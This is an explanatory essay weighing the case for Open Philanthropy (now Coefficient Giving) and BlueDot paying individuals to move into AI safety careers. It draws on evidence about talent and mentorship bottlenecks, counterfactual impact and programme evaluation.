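# Should Open Philanthropy pay individuals to change careers into AI safety? The arguments and the evidence

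## What does Open Philanthropy fund, and why?

AI safety is the field that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Some people in the field do technical research on how AI systems behave and how to test them. Others work on government policy, computer security, or bringing more people into the field. *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, treats this last kind of work as a career path in itself. Employers include research non-profits, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and the safety teams of AI companies.

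Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker in San Francisco, began to fund this work in 2015. Its founding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who have committed to giving away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. On 18 November 2025 the organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving. By then it had helped the couple give more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Under the new name, it kept the same mission but planned to advise many more donors and to turn its programme areas into funds that outsiders can pay into.

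As well as making grants to organisations, the funder pays individuals who want to move into work on global catastrophic risks, which are risks of severe or even irreversible harm to people across the world. Its programme for this, career development and transition funding (CDTF), gives priority to risks from AI and biology. Relatively few people research such risks or work full time to prevent them, according to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, which describes the fund that includes the programme.

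These grants have critics. Writers on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people in and around the field debate strategy, disagree about whether AI safety is short of people, whether recipients would have changed careers without the money, and what happens to them if they don't find a job afterwards.

### How a grant works

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* invites applications from people in any country and at any career stage. The money can pay for a master's degree or doctorate, an unpaid internship, a postdoctoral position, a professional certificate, an online course, or independent study or career exploration. One example of a suitable applicant is a recent physics PhD who wants six months for a self-guided machine learning course and some projects in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Another is an experienced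 management consultant who would spend three months looking for ways to use their skills to address catastrophic risk and applying for jobs.

People in the field would call both of these upskilling grants, a loose term for money that covers someone's living costs while they learn skills for AI safety work, usually without an employer. A fellowship, by contrast, is a fixed-term and usually paid training programme in which participants do a project, often under a mentor. MATS, the largest fellowship in technical AI safety, runs for 12 weeks and pays $1,250 a week plus a computing allowance, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). MATS fellows join a cohort and report to an experienced researcher, while the physics PhD in the example has to plan their own curriculum and find their own peers.

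The application consists of a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a budget of up to half a page, a CV of up to two pages, any academic transcripts, and answers to a few further questions. Someone applying to several law schools and public policy courses with one career in mind sends a single application, while someone choosing between policy school and a history doctorate sends two. There is no closing date. Coefficient Giving aims to review each proposal within six weeks, though it does not promise to. It may consult outside advisers, and it sometimes holds a brief video interview. It has no quota and intends to fund every application that clears its general bar.

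Reviewers look first for applicants who have already thought seriously about catastrophic risk and are able to contribute something substantial. They accept that a plan may be uncertain or even unlikely to work out, but the applicant has to explain how the activity leads to a career and how that career would reduce the risk. The grant also has to make a difference to what the applicant can do.

Recipients must report any other income they receive during the grant period, whether from paid work, a fellowship or another grant, and those on a degree course must also report changes in their enrolment. Coefficient Giving may then change the amount or length of the grant. For example, someone who finds paid work in the fourth month of a six-month grant may lose the money for the last two months.

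The programme's page lists four past recipients, two of whom show how differently people use the money. Alexandra Souly left a software engineering job at Microsoft and used the grant for a master's degree in machine learning at University College London and a summer of preparation before it. Souly later joined the UK AI Security Institute. Bryce Cai, a former start-up founder, asked for three to six months of living costs to work through introductory projects in technical AI safety, then dropped the plan when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered an internship that became a full-time job. These cases illustrate what a grant can pay for, but Coefficient Giving chose them to present its programme, so they are poor evidence of how the average recipient fares.

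### How the programme grew, and how large it is

CDTF began in 2020 as Open Philanthropy's "early-career funding program", meant mainly to support graduate study. In an early call for applications, Open Philanthropy limited it to early-career people who did not qualify for its separate scheme for careers in biosecurity.

Open Philanthropy widened the programme in late 2023. By 19 December, *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (Hazell, 2023) was referring readers to "recent updates" to it. Open Philanthropy had given the programme its present name, opened it explicitly to people later in their careers, and merged the Biosecurity Scholarship into it. It also stated that internships, self-study and exploration were eligible, though it said it had already been funding these in practice. Its opinion of degrees had not changed, and it expected them to keep taking a large fraction of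 the grants. Many recipients are therefore probably students on ordinary degree courses, although the public argument about the programme tends to be about people who quit a job to study alone.

Open Philanthropy has awarded modest sums through this programme. In April 2025 it put the total for 2022 to 2024 at $6,725,013. In June 2025 Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* put the total for 2022 to 2025 at $7,486,651. This is the latest published total, and it can cover only the first half of 2025. Two separate entries titled *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* cover the earlier scholarships: about $1.77 million in February 2021 and, according to Open Philanthropy's entry, about $4.83 million in February 2022. If none of the entries overlap, the programme awarded roughly $14.1 million in its first five years, for biosecurity and other long-term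 causes as well as AI.

These totals may well be too low. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Our process for publishing grant pages* that it published "almost all" of its grants and withheld some for reasons of safety, impact or privacy. Since 2023 it has also left individuals' names off most grant pages, and it does not state how many recipients the published totals cover. An outsider therefore cannot calculate the size of a typical grant or track where a group of recipients ended up.

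Even if the published figures greatly undercount CDTF grants, the programme is a small part of the funder's spending on people. The team responsible for this area gave away more than $150 million in 2025 alone, and the published CDTF total for 2022 to 2025 is less than a twentieth of that. Most of the remaining argument for the programme has to come from the team's reasons for its overall spending.

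### The multiplier argument

Coefficient Giving calls this larger area capacity-building, which means work to increase the number and ability of people working on a problem, rather than work on the problem itself. Its call for proposals, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, gives examples such as a workshop for researchers who evaluate language models and a reading group for machine learning engineers in New York. The capacity-building team has 11 staff, a third of the funder's grantmaking capacity on AI. Its largest grantees include MATS, 80,000 Hours and BlueDot Impact, a British organisation that runs AI safety courses.

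Asya Bergal set out the reasoning in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (March 2026). Bergal works on the team but wrote in a personal capacity. Bergal calls the basic multiplier argument the naive case. Instead of spending a little time on direct work, a person can use that time to get an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of the friend's life. This almost doubles what the person achieves over a lifetime, because it adds a second career.

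The idea is easy to put as arithmetic, though Bergal does not do so. Let one career of direct work count as 1. Suppose that recruiting takes up a fraction *f* of the recruiter's career and succeeds with probability *p*, and that the recruit's career is worth *q* times the recruiter's. The expected total is then

(1 − *f*) + *pq*,

which is greater than 1 whenever *pq* is greater than *f*. If recruiting takes a twentieth of a career, is certain to work and brings in an equal, the total is 1.95. If it works one time in ten and the recruit is half as productive, *pq* is also a twentieth, and the recruiter might as well have stayed at the desk.

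Bergal says the argument depends on how valuable the recruiter's forgone direct work is and how tractable it is to persuade people of similar talent. The evidence for tractability is two surveys by the team of what had influenced people's careers, and a set of personal accounts that Bergal describes as to some extent cherry-picked. Bergal has no rigorous way to compare the value of the forgone work, and concludes from intuition that many of the latest hires at organisations such as METR, RAND and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help to lead capacity-building organisations, and would do more good there. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the research group Redwood Research, was more guarded when Bergal put this to him. He did not know how many of them had the ability, but thought that those who did should strongly consider it.

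The simple version also credits the recruiter with the recruit's whole career, which is correct only if the recruit would otherwise have done nothing of value for the field.

One reader of the post guessed that perhaps half of the people who start serious work on AI safety in the coming year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and so favored spending less on the earliest stages of recruitment. Someone replied that people, including some university students, often go from first interest to useful work in under a year. That answers the objection fairly well for a three-month grant, but less well for a doctorate, because the student may not be looking for a job until the end of the decade.

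Bergal also acknowledges that capacity-building can do harm. It can misrepresent the field's ideas to a wide audience, put off people who might have been sympathetic, or give influence to people who make the field worse. Bergal counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, among the substantial negatives. Bergal's best guess is that the good has clearly outweighed the harm.

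This supports paying individuals less clearly than it may seem to. The post is mainly an appeal to talented people to start and join organisations. Its list of what tends to work consists of written and video content, local and university groups, training programmes and events, with career advice and shared offices as extras. Grants to individuals are not on the list, but in the post's personal accounts Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, called personal grants "super important". He had received one from the Long-Term Future Fund, a separate funder. A grantmaker also pays the cost *f* in dollars rather than in years of its own staff's careers, so CDTF should be compared with whatever else the same dollars could buy. Another of Coefficient Giving's funds made that comparison explicitly when it judged career organisations by the number of high-impact career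 changes they could bring about for their budget. Coefficient Giving made 28 grants in that round, and most of the money went to fellowships and structured placements.

### BlueDot's career transition grants

BlueDot also gives money to individuals, but on different terms. Its *Career Transition Grants* run from $20,000 to $200,000, and by November 2026 it had awarded 84 of them, totalling $5.3 million, or about $63,000 each. By comparison, a MATS fellow's stipend for the full 12 weeks is $15,000. BlueDot also makes small, quick grants to people who need less. BlueDot's *Grants* lists 1,359 of these, totalling $4.3 million, or a little over $3,000 each.

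BlueDot supervises the recipients of its transition grants fairly closely. They must work on the transition full time and send a weekly update on what they produced, what they learned and how they are progressing against agreed milestones. A BlueDot staff member holds regular check-ins to test the plan, helps decide whether to continue, change or narrow it, and may introduce the recipient to people in the field. Recipients submit a written report at the end. If they find a full-time job during the grant, they return the unspent money to BlueDot. CDTF's published terms don't require anything like the weekly update, and the duties they list concern income and enrolment.

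CDTF was originally meant to fund degrees, whereas BlueDot generally declines to pay for a master's or a PhD because it thinks that, for most people, a degree is not the most direct route into useful work. BlueDot also looks for applicants who have already begun to move into the field and can show recent research, writing or other work. That emphasis appears to be fairly new. In the spring of 2026, BlueDot described the grant as a way to focus on upskilling, exploring opportunities and building a network. By November, the first use it listed was producing research, policy work or some other substantial output.

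In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would assess applications for career development and transition funding (CDTF) jointly with BlueDot for "the next several weeks", while keeping the final decision for itself. The notice was still up in July. Neither organisation appears to have announced an end to the arrangement or published any results from it. Coefficient Giving still listed CDTF among its open opportunities in an autumn 2026 newsletter, and BlueDot continues to take applications for its own grants.

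## Is AI safety short of people, or of mentors and jobs?

CDTF and BlueDot's transition grants both prepare people for jobs that somebody else must provide, so their value depends on what keeps AI safety organisations from growing. A grant that turns a physicist into a safety researcher helps if these organisations have work and funds but can't find able people. If they can't take on beginners because nobody has time to supervise them, it just adds another applicant.

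In a simple model, the number of people hired in a year is the smaller of *a*, the number who are good enough for the jobs on offer, and *s*, the number of new colleagues existing staff have time to supervise. If *a* is 300 and *s* is 200, paying for another 50 people to reach the standard leaves hiring at 200. If *a* is 200 and *s* is 300, all 50 are hired. The model leaves out two things in the funder's favour: a larger pool lets employers pick better people, and some of today's juniors will be supervisors in a few years. A more serious fault is that it treats all jobs as alike, when a field can have too many qualified applicants for one kind of job and too few for another.

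The evidence comes from fellowships, employers and funders, and none of it follows CDTF recipients in particular.

### Too few supervisors

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Weronika Żurek, spring 2026) draws on every document she could find from the previous three years or so on hiring and training in the field. Żurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. In an interview BlueDot published in October, its founder, Dewi Erwan, estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people work full time on making AI go well. On those figures, the fellowships would produce nearly one trainee a year for every person already in the field. Still, Żurek found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

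The best account of what happens to the trainees afterwards comes from MATS, whose interviewer, John Teichman, spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They said that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops. Extra money doesn't change that, so a team with a full budget may still be unable to grow. Its leader therefore looks for someone who can choose a research question, work alone and contribute at once, which usually means an experienced researcher. A bad hire would use up supervision that the team can't spare, so managers put most weight on a reference from a trusted colleague who has worked with the candidate, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications.

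This is why fellowships matter so much as a route into jobs. They give an established researcher several months to watch someone work. But some employers told Teichman that even three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. A few large organisations were exceptions to the general pattern, in that they could supervise more people but couldn't get the posts through their own bureaucracy.

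Teichman describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, so it has no figures for how many teams are short of supervisors or by how much. Still, an organisation that trains junior researchers has little reason to exaggerate how hard it is to place them. Żurek reached the same conclusion but relied heavily on material from MATS, so the two findings aren't independent.

### Too few able people

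Erwan holds the opposite view, and explained in the October interview why he thinks talent is the bottleneck for AI safety. BlueDot, whose business is training, argued in a description of its plans for a start-up studio that the field must grow from about 2,000 full-time workers to 100,000 by 2030 to prevent the worst outcomes. Even from a base of 2,500 in 2026, the workforce would have to grow to about two and a half times its size every year for four years. BlueDot's figure is an estimate of how many workers safety requires, not how many the field could employ now.

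Funders have better evidence, because they see which proposals arrive. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (December 2025) that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI had no significant project behind them. He said the main reason was that he and other funders received no promising applications for most of them. His examples included policy work in neglected countries, software to stop thieves from copying a company's AI models, tools for spotting dangerous AI behaviour in everyday use, and technology for checking that countries keep to an AI treaty.

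His team responds with what he calls active grantmaking, in which staff define a project, search for someone who could found it, and persuade that person to take the money. This takes far more staff time than judging applications, and by May 2026 the team had closed one of its open calls for proposals to make room for it. Muehlhauser was recruiting for this work when he wrote, which gave him a reason to stress the gaps. But he reads the proposals himself, and his claim that good ones don't arrive is hard to reconcile with the idea that only supervision is in short supply, because a founder doesn't need a place on someone else's team.

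It is less clear that more training would produce such founders. In Muehlhauser's examples, the missing person is someone who can build an organisation in a specialised area, and much of his team's success so far came from finding people outside its own networks who then built large new organisations with its funding. Żurek found only anecdotal evidence of a shortage of founders, and thought support for founders might be scarcer.

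### How a post can attract hundreds of applicants and stay empty

*Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (2025) describes its writer's applications for about 25 jobs connected with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and overlaps with AI safety. Each job drew hundreds of candidates, and one drew more than 1,200. Figures like these make talk of a shortage look absurd to many applicants.

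Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run programmes for people entering the field, reported in April 2026 that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. A non-research vacancy, they said, may attract hundreds of applicants but only zero to five who meet the core requirements: commitment to the mission, real knowledge of AI safety, and general competence. They drew on their own hiring and on conversations with about 30 senior leaders. Applicants can see how many people apply for a job, but not how many of them make the shortlist.

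In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Muehlhauser wrote that his organisation, Coefficient Giving, routinely hired fewer people per round than it had planned. It had just extended a deadline because it had too few applications. In the comments, a rejected candidate later posted a rejection letter that put the total number of applications at more than 1,500. The candidate concluded that the bottleneck was imaginary.

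Other readers asked why Coefficient Giving didn't hire the runner-up. Muehlhauser said that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if the post stayed unfilled, the money usually went unspent for another year. He answered that the organisation turns down anyone below its standard for the role, partly because managers' time is also scarce. Someone replied that it should then hire more managers.

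The critics have a point about the harm done by leaving posts empty. When a vacancy delays $30 million of grants, even a moderately good grantmaker is very valuable, unless that person's mistakes would waste much of the money. Muehlhauser gave no figures for how much worse the runners-up would be, so an outsider can't tell whether the hiring standard is right. But the 1,500 applications don't prove that it is wrong. The first thing the letter listed as setting the stronger candidates apart was meaningful earlier involvement with AI safety, biosecurity or a similar field, which most people who see a job advertisement on a general website won't have.

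In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) asked how a neglected field could turn away so many strong candidates. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied in February 2026 with much the same two reasons: people with excellent credentials often lack the particular skills and background knowledge for a post, and organisations may need more people in the long run but be unable to manage them now. Nick responded that the shortage is then in middle management and training rather than talent in general, so money should go there. He added that technology companies hired and trained imperfect candidates during the pandemic, when they thought demand was urgent.

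Nick's reply is strong and fits what the employers told MATS. But it doesn't show that the field has enough people, because a shortage of managers is also a shortage of people. Employers lack people with both experience and knowledge of the field. Żurek wrote that candidates for senior operations jobs are mostly either committed juniors without experience or experienced people without the commitment.

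Some fellowship places may also go unfilled because of poor selection. Żurek found that many fellowships take fewer participants than they have room for, despite thousands of applicants. Few applicants may be good enough, but it could equally be that reviewers with a few minutes for each application miss good candidates, since even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well.

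### The market by type of job

The job market in AI safety varies greatly by role. The figures here are spring 2026 estimates by Żurek and by Kairos and Constellation.

| Type of job | Supply | What employers struggle to find |
|---|---|---|
| Junior research | Most of the 2,000–2,500 research fellows a year | People who need little supervision |
| Senior research | Few programmes aim at this group | Mentors, research managers, people who can set a research agenda |
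| AI security | Very few training programmes | Security specialists, above all for AI companies |
| Policy | Perhaps several hundred fellows a year, from 15–20 fellowships | People with both technical and policy knowledge; experienced political operators |
| Generalist | About 300 fellows a year, from about seven fellowships | Heads of operations, programme managers, chiefs of staff |
| Grantmaking | 30–60 people do this work worldwide | Good judgement combined with knowledge of the field |

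For research roles, the employers MATS interviewed still mainly wanted people who can run experiments quickly on an existing agenda. Most of the technical organisations expected to place more value, within two years, on people who can open up new lines of research. Żurek says research managers are particularly hard to find, although the job doesn't require a brilliant researcher. AI companies also need people who can turn a safety idea into part of a commercial product, a need that fellowships hardly meet. This work requires years of software engineering experience, and the companies mostly fill those posts from their existing staff.

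Security looks like the clearest gap. Żurek cites an analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board in which nearly half the vacancies at AI companies called for information security skills. Training for experienced people has since begun to appear. In November 2026 cleverhack added three programmes to its map of routes into the field: a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, a paid research placement at Anthropic for established technical leaders, and a course in Washington for technical people moving into policy.

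The evidence is weakest for the policy row. Żurek found almost no public information on what policy organisations need, and the fullest account dated from 2023. The claim that they want technical knowledge and political experience rests partly on unpublished data, and MATS interviewed fewer people in governance than in technical work. Its governance interviewees said that many technically strong candidates don't know which government agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Much of that knowledge comes only from working inside an institution. Policy jobs are also tied to places such as Washington and Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law or policy degree, so an able person may be unable to take a vacant post even with more study.

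Generalists do the operations, management, recruiting and events work that lets researchers focus on research. For specialised tasks such as finance or law, organisations can usually hire from outside the field. Kairos and Constellation say the hard jobs to fill are those such as running a training programme, where someone who doesn't know the field well wouldn't notice which opportunities matter. They estimated that the existing routes led to only five to ten hires a year in field-building, the branch of generalist work that brings new people and organisations into AI safety. Their post also announced a new three-month programme for 15 to 30 generalists, so they had an interest in presenting generalists as scarce.

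Chris Clay argued in 2025 that training focused too much on researchers. Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships for researchers and knew of only three for other kinds of work. Clay reasoned that because nearly every way into the field tests research ability, many people who now run organisations or talk to politicians are doing what they are second best at. Clay added that someone outstanding at advocacy but just below the standard for research never gets in. An experienced hiring manager objected that technical people can learn to manage on the job, but managers can't easily learn enough about the technical work to set priorities.

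The imbalance in training doesn't prove a shortage by itself. Kairos and Constellation estimate that the field already has a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles, roughly the same ratio as among the trainees. Their reports of near-empty shortlists are better evidence, though these are anecdotes from organisations in their own networks.

Muehlhauser described grantmaking as the job most in need of people. One reader of his May post tested this by dividing about 1,400 people in the field by about 50 grantmakers, which gives 28 workers per grantmaker and seemed manageable. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the relevant comparison is with everyone who could be working in the field if they got funding. That is fair, but nobody knows how large that group is. Muehlhauser also said that his team had hired several people straight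 from university or graduate school who were soon directing large sums, but that it could take only so many of them before it needed more experienced managers. The shortage of supervisors therefore affects grantmaking too.

### Will AI overtake the newcomers?

All of this assumes that the work will still exist when a trainee is ready. The commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* who guessed that half of new entrants would never catch up with AI systems in research ability expected AI to surpass top human experts in 2028. In the March 2026 exchange that followed, the commenter argued that mentors take on juniors partly because juniors contribute to the work. If an AI system contributes more, mentors have less reason to take on juniors, who then lose their main way of becoming senior.

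One reply was that newcomers use the same AI systems to learn faster and fill gaps in their skills, so they no longer need five years of research experience to contribute usefully. The commenter answered that someone without a basic understanding of AI safety would only be managing a group of AI agents, which another agent could do. Another reply was that people do most of their good by informing the public and policymakers, and only a small part through research. The commenter accepted that the worry applies much less to policy and communications.

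The employers in the MATS interviews somewhat support the worry. They found that senior engineers get far more out of AI tools because they notice when the generated code is badly designed, while juniors often accept bad code that someone then has to rewrite. A year ago, these employers expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years.

One person replied that many newcomers become useful in under a year. They were relying on their own experience and gave no figures, and successful newcomers are easier to remember than those who drifted away. Kairos and Constellation likewise reported that motivated juniors learn quickly enough to be worth training even if less than three years remain, but they were talking about generalists. There is a strong case that junior researchers need to be able to start contributing soon.

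### Which applicants each diagnosis favours

If the field is short of supervisors, the most valuable CDTF applicant is someone who will soon be able to supervise others. An engineering manager who needs four months to learn the field could go on to manage a research team. The recent physics PhD in Coefficient Giving's example, who wants to spend six months on self-guided study, is in a weaker position. Studying alone takes none of the mentors' time, but it doesn't lead to a reference from a researcher whom employers trust, as a fellowship would. Doctoral students are supervised by a university, which leaves the field's own mentors free, but they arrive several years later, when junior research jobs may be scarcer.

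If AI safety is short of able researchers, the physicist is a much better bet, since an employer with time to supervise would hire a promising beginner and finish the training on the job. The evidence for such a shortage is weak in junior research but considerably stronger for security specialists, experienced managers and generalists, so the management consultant in Coefficient Giving's other example looks like a good candidate. The consultant lacks knowledge of the field, which is hard to get from reading alone. CDTF also funds people to do unpaid internships, and three months inside an AI safety organisation would probably teach more than three months of exploring from home. A placement in a government office would likewise give a technical applicant who wants to work in policy the institutional knowledge that employers find lacking. A law or policy degree makes more sense for an applicant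 who wants a particular government post and can't get it without one.

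## Would the recipients have entered the field anyway?

Even if a recipient gets a job that employers struggle to fill, the grant may have achieved nothing, because they might have got the job without it. In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety published an audit of 17 of the field's training programmes on the EA Forum. The auditor argued that a placement makes the field grow only if the person would not have entered otherwise and the employer would not have found someone equally good.

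### The cost of one extra worker

The same reasoning applies to grants. In an invented example, a $40,000 grant raises someone's chance of entering the field from 50% to 60%, and the employer's next choice for the job would have been 90% as good.

| What the funder counts | Expected number per grant | Cost of one |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients who enter the field | 0.6 | about $67,000 |
| Recipients who enter only because of the grant | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | $400,000 |
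| Extra work done, in whole workers | 0.1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.01 | $4 million |

A funder that counts placements would therefore understate the cost of an extra worker by a factor of 60. The final step, which raises the cost from $400,000 to $4 million by subtracting what the runner-up would have contributed, depends heavily on the type of job. Junior research posts attract many qualified applicants, so the runner-up may be almost as good as the person hired. If a head of operations post would otherwise have stayed empty, there is no runner-up to subtract, and the cost falls back to $400,000. The $4 million figure is also too high if the runner-up takes another job in the field that nobody else would have filled.

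The table leaves out the value of people entering the field sooner. If the grant also lets the 50% who would have come anyway start four months earlier, it adds an average of two months of work per grant, before any allowance for the next-best hire. A 10% chance of an extra worker is worth 3.6 months of work if that person has three useful years ahead, and three years of work if they have a 30-year career. Earlier entry therefore matters much more to a funder who expects AI systems to take over the work soon.

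### What the funders require

Coefficient Giving requires that its money make a difference, but it judges this by applicants' access to other funding. Applicants must be unable to find enough money elsewhere, or have only offers with significant restrictions, such as a doctoral stipend that limits their research topic or requires them to teach. It may turn down a promising applicant who already has equivalent support.

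This requirement prevents CDTF from paying for something another funder would have paid for, but it doesn't establish that the person's career depends on the grant. A student with no scholarship meets the requirement even if they would have borrowed the money and taken the same degree, and so does an engineer who would have studied in the evenings and changed jobs a year later.

BlueDot is more lenient. It asks how the money would change the timing, focus, ambition, quality or likelihood of the transition, and doesn't require that the transition be impossible without its help. This question is closer to the one that matters, although almost anyone can truthfully answer that money would let them start sooner. Neither funder's published criteria mention who else might have taken the job.

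A grantmaker can also consider what each applicant would do without a grant. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give an example in a report on the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which gave Joseph Bloom $50,000 for six months of research into how a small AI model makes decisions. The fund manager Thomas Larsen expected that Bloom would otherwise look for other funding and, failing that, for an engineering job at a safety organisation. Larsen thought people generally get more done in an organisation than alone, and encouraged Bloom to apply for such jobs, but judged that the competition would probably be too strong. If Bloom had been likely to get an offer, the same reasoning would have counted against the grant, because it could have kept him out of a better position.

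### What recipients say

Bryce Cai, who now works at SecureBio, told Coefficient Giving that the move would have taken several months longer without the CDTF grant. Julian Hazell, who now makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, said in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that he would probably have entered the field eventually, but that a career development grant from the funder and a fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, had made him useful much faster.

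The LTFF gave Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, $30,103 in February 2022 for AI safety research. He had worried about whether such work was financially responsible and how it would affect a stable career. After getting the grant, he felt he had no excuse left, and he was encouraged that someone would bet money on him. But he had already taken a master's degree and begun a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for AI safety work, so he might well have entered the field without the grant. He also said that Apollo would definitely not exist without MATS. If the LTFF and MATS each claimed full credit for Apollo, it would be counted twice.

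Cai and Hazell describe entering the field earlier than they otherwise would have. In the invented example, that is the smaller of the two benefits unless careers in the field are short. For Cecil Abungu, another CDTF recipient, the benefit was time for research and for his work at an AI governance programme in Africa. He said that without the grant he would probably have had to take other work to pay for his doctorate.

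The funder chose all of these cases. Coefficient Giving picked Cai and Abungu for the programme's page, and Asya Bergal, who works there, picked Hazell and Hobbhahn for a post in favour of this kind of spending. Someone who took a grant and went back to their old job would be unlikely to appear in either place.

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026), an EA Forum post that discusses both BlueDot's and Coefficient Giving's transition grants, argues that a grant rarely prompts an experienced person to change careers. People with established careers don't usually come across a video about AI risk, decide to start again, and apply for money. Something else has to interest them first. The post proposes identifying people by their track record, inviting them to a short workshop, and offering grants to those who then want to move. The organisers of an event called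 Praxis had already tried the first part with champion debaters, whom they found through competition results.

If this is right, a grant on its own mostly reaches people who have already decided to move, and mainly affects how soon and how well they do it. One reader of the proposal wasn't sure that making the move easier was wise, because the difficulty helps select committed people, but admitted that family obligations can stop even someone very committed. A parent with a mortgage, for example, may be unable to move without the money, so the case for paying individuals is fairly good on this point.

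### The funder's survey of influences

In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team tried to measure its influence on a larger scale with two similar surveys of people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to. In the 2023 survey, 329 people listed the four most important influences on their careers, without being given options. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came first, with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20% and a series of effective altruism conferences with 12%.

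Only 4%, or 14 people, named Open Philanthropy itself. Some may have meant a grant, and others its research or a job there. Bergal doesn't report how many of the 329 had received a personal grant, so we can't learn much about CDTF from this figure. Fourteen mentions would be impressive if 20 people had received one, but disappointing if 150 had.

Bergal acknowledges that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity-building themselves. Respondents also knew who was running the survey, which may have brought the funder's own grantees to mind. The answers mostly reflect events between 2020 and 2022. More fundamentally, the sample consists of people who entered the field or came close to it, and leaves out those who went through the same programmes and did something else. Even an important influence may have been unnecessary, since a respondent who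 credits a university group might otherwise have learned about AI risk from a friend the following year.

The survey is good evidence that many people in the field went through programmes Open Philanthropy funded. It is much weaker evidence that they would otherwise be working in another field, and it is barely relevant to grants to individuals.

### What a comparison group would add

None of the 17 programmes in the 2026 audit had published the comparison needed to settle the matter. They included MATS, BlueDot's courses and 15 other fellowships, courses and similar programmes. The auditor found:

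| Published by the programme | Number out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, randomised trial or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Measures of success fixed before a cohort began | 0 |
| The response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Methodological caveats beside the headline figure | 2 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |

Programmes that discussed their counterfactual impact, the difference they made to what would have happened anyway, asked participants to estimate it. In an alumni survey by MATS, which was among the most open programmes, 46% responded and 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor thought that people this motivated were especially likely to have found another way into the field. This is a bigger concern for CDTF, because a MATS fellow without a stipend still gets a mentor and a cohort, while someone who would study at home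 without a CDTF grant needs the grant much less.

As a remedy, the auditor proposes a regression discontinuity design. Programmes score applicants and admit those above a cutoff. Because the scores are imprecise, applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be about equally able, so a difference in their later careers probably comes from the programme. The main measure would be whether someone works full time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, which researchers can often check from public profiles.

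Some evidence suggests that the scores are imprecise. A senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The average barely changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who eventually did best had started out as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, objected that the programme's main aim is to get talented people into the field as fast as possible, and that it doesn't need to be the only reason anyone gets a job. In an earlier survey, 78% of respondents had said that their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS. Kidd also opposed other readers' suggestions that MATS admit some applicants at random, because its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and the most valuable results, such as new organisations,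 take 6 to 18 months to appear. He thought artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) might be only a few years away, so a weaker cohort now could be harmful.

These are serious objections to randomisation, but the auditor's design doesn't require it. Researchers could use decisions that programmes made years ago, without changing which fellows mentors work with. They could also compare how long accepted and rejected applicants took to find a first job in the field, to measure the acceleration that Kidd cares about.

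Someone who works on ML4Good, a series of AI safety courses, gave a better reason for caution. Of 15 participants, the best three may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and a comparison of applicants near the cutoff would leave those three out. When another reader raised a similar concern, the auditor answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it. A funder could use the proposed study to decide whether to pay for a few more places, but not to judge whether the programme as a whole is worthwhile. Most cohorts are also too small to give a clear result, so the auditor suggested pooling data from several programmes.

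Unpublished evidence may exist. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had not published the results. ML4Good published its own impact assessment in response to the audit and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

The audit did not cover CDTF, but a similar study of CDTF seems feasible, because Coefficient Giving judges applications against a general bar and so presumably has some that fell just short. Researchers would have to exclude applicants it rejected because they already had money, since those people may have done the same thing with someone else's grant. They would also have to record which rejected applicants later got a BlueDot grant, or the rejected group would look more successful without funding than it was.

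### The Long-Term Future Fund's missing results

The LTFF could have provided the best public evidence on grants like CDTF's. Bergal and colleagues report that it paid out 327 grants totaling $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023. Many went to individuals who wanted to retrain. One, an academic philosopher, received $60,000 for a year of study and independent research in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

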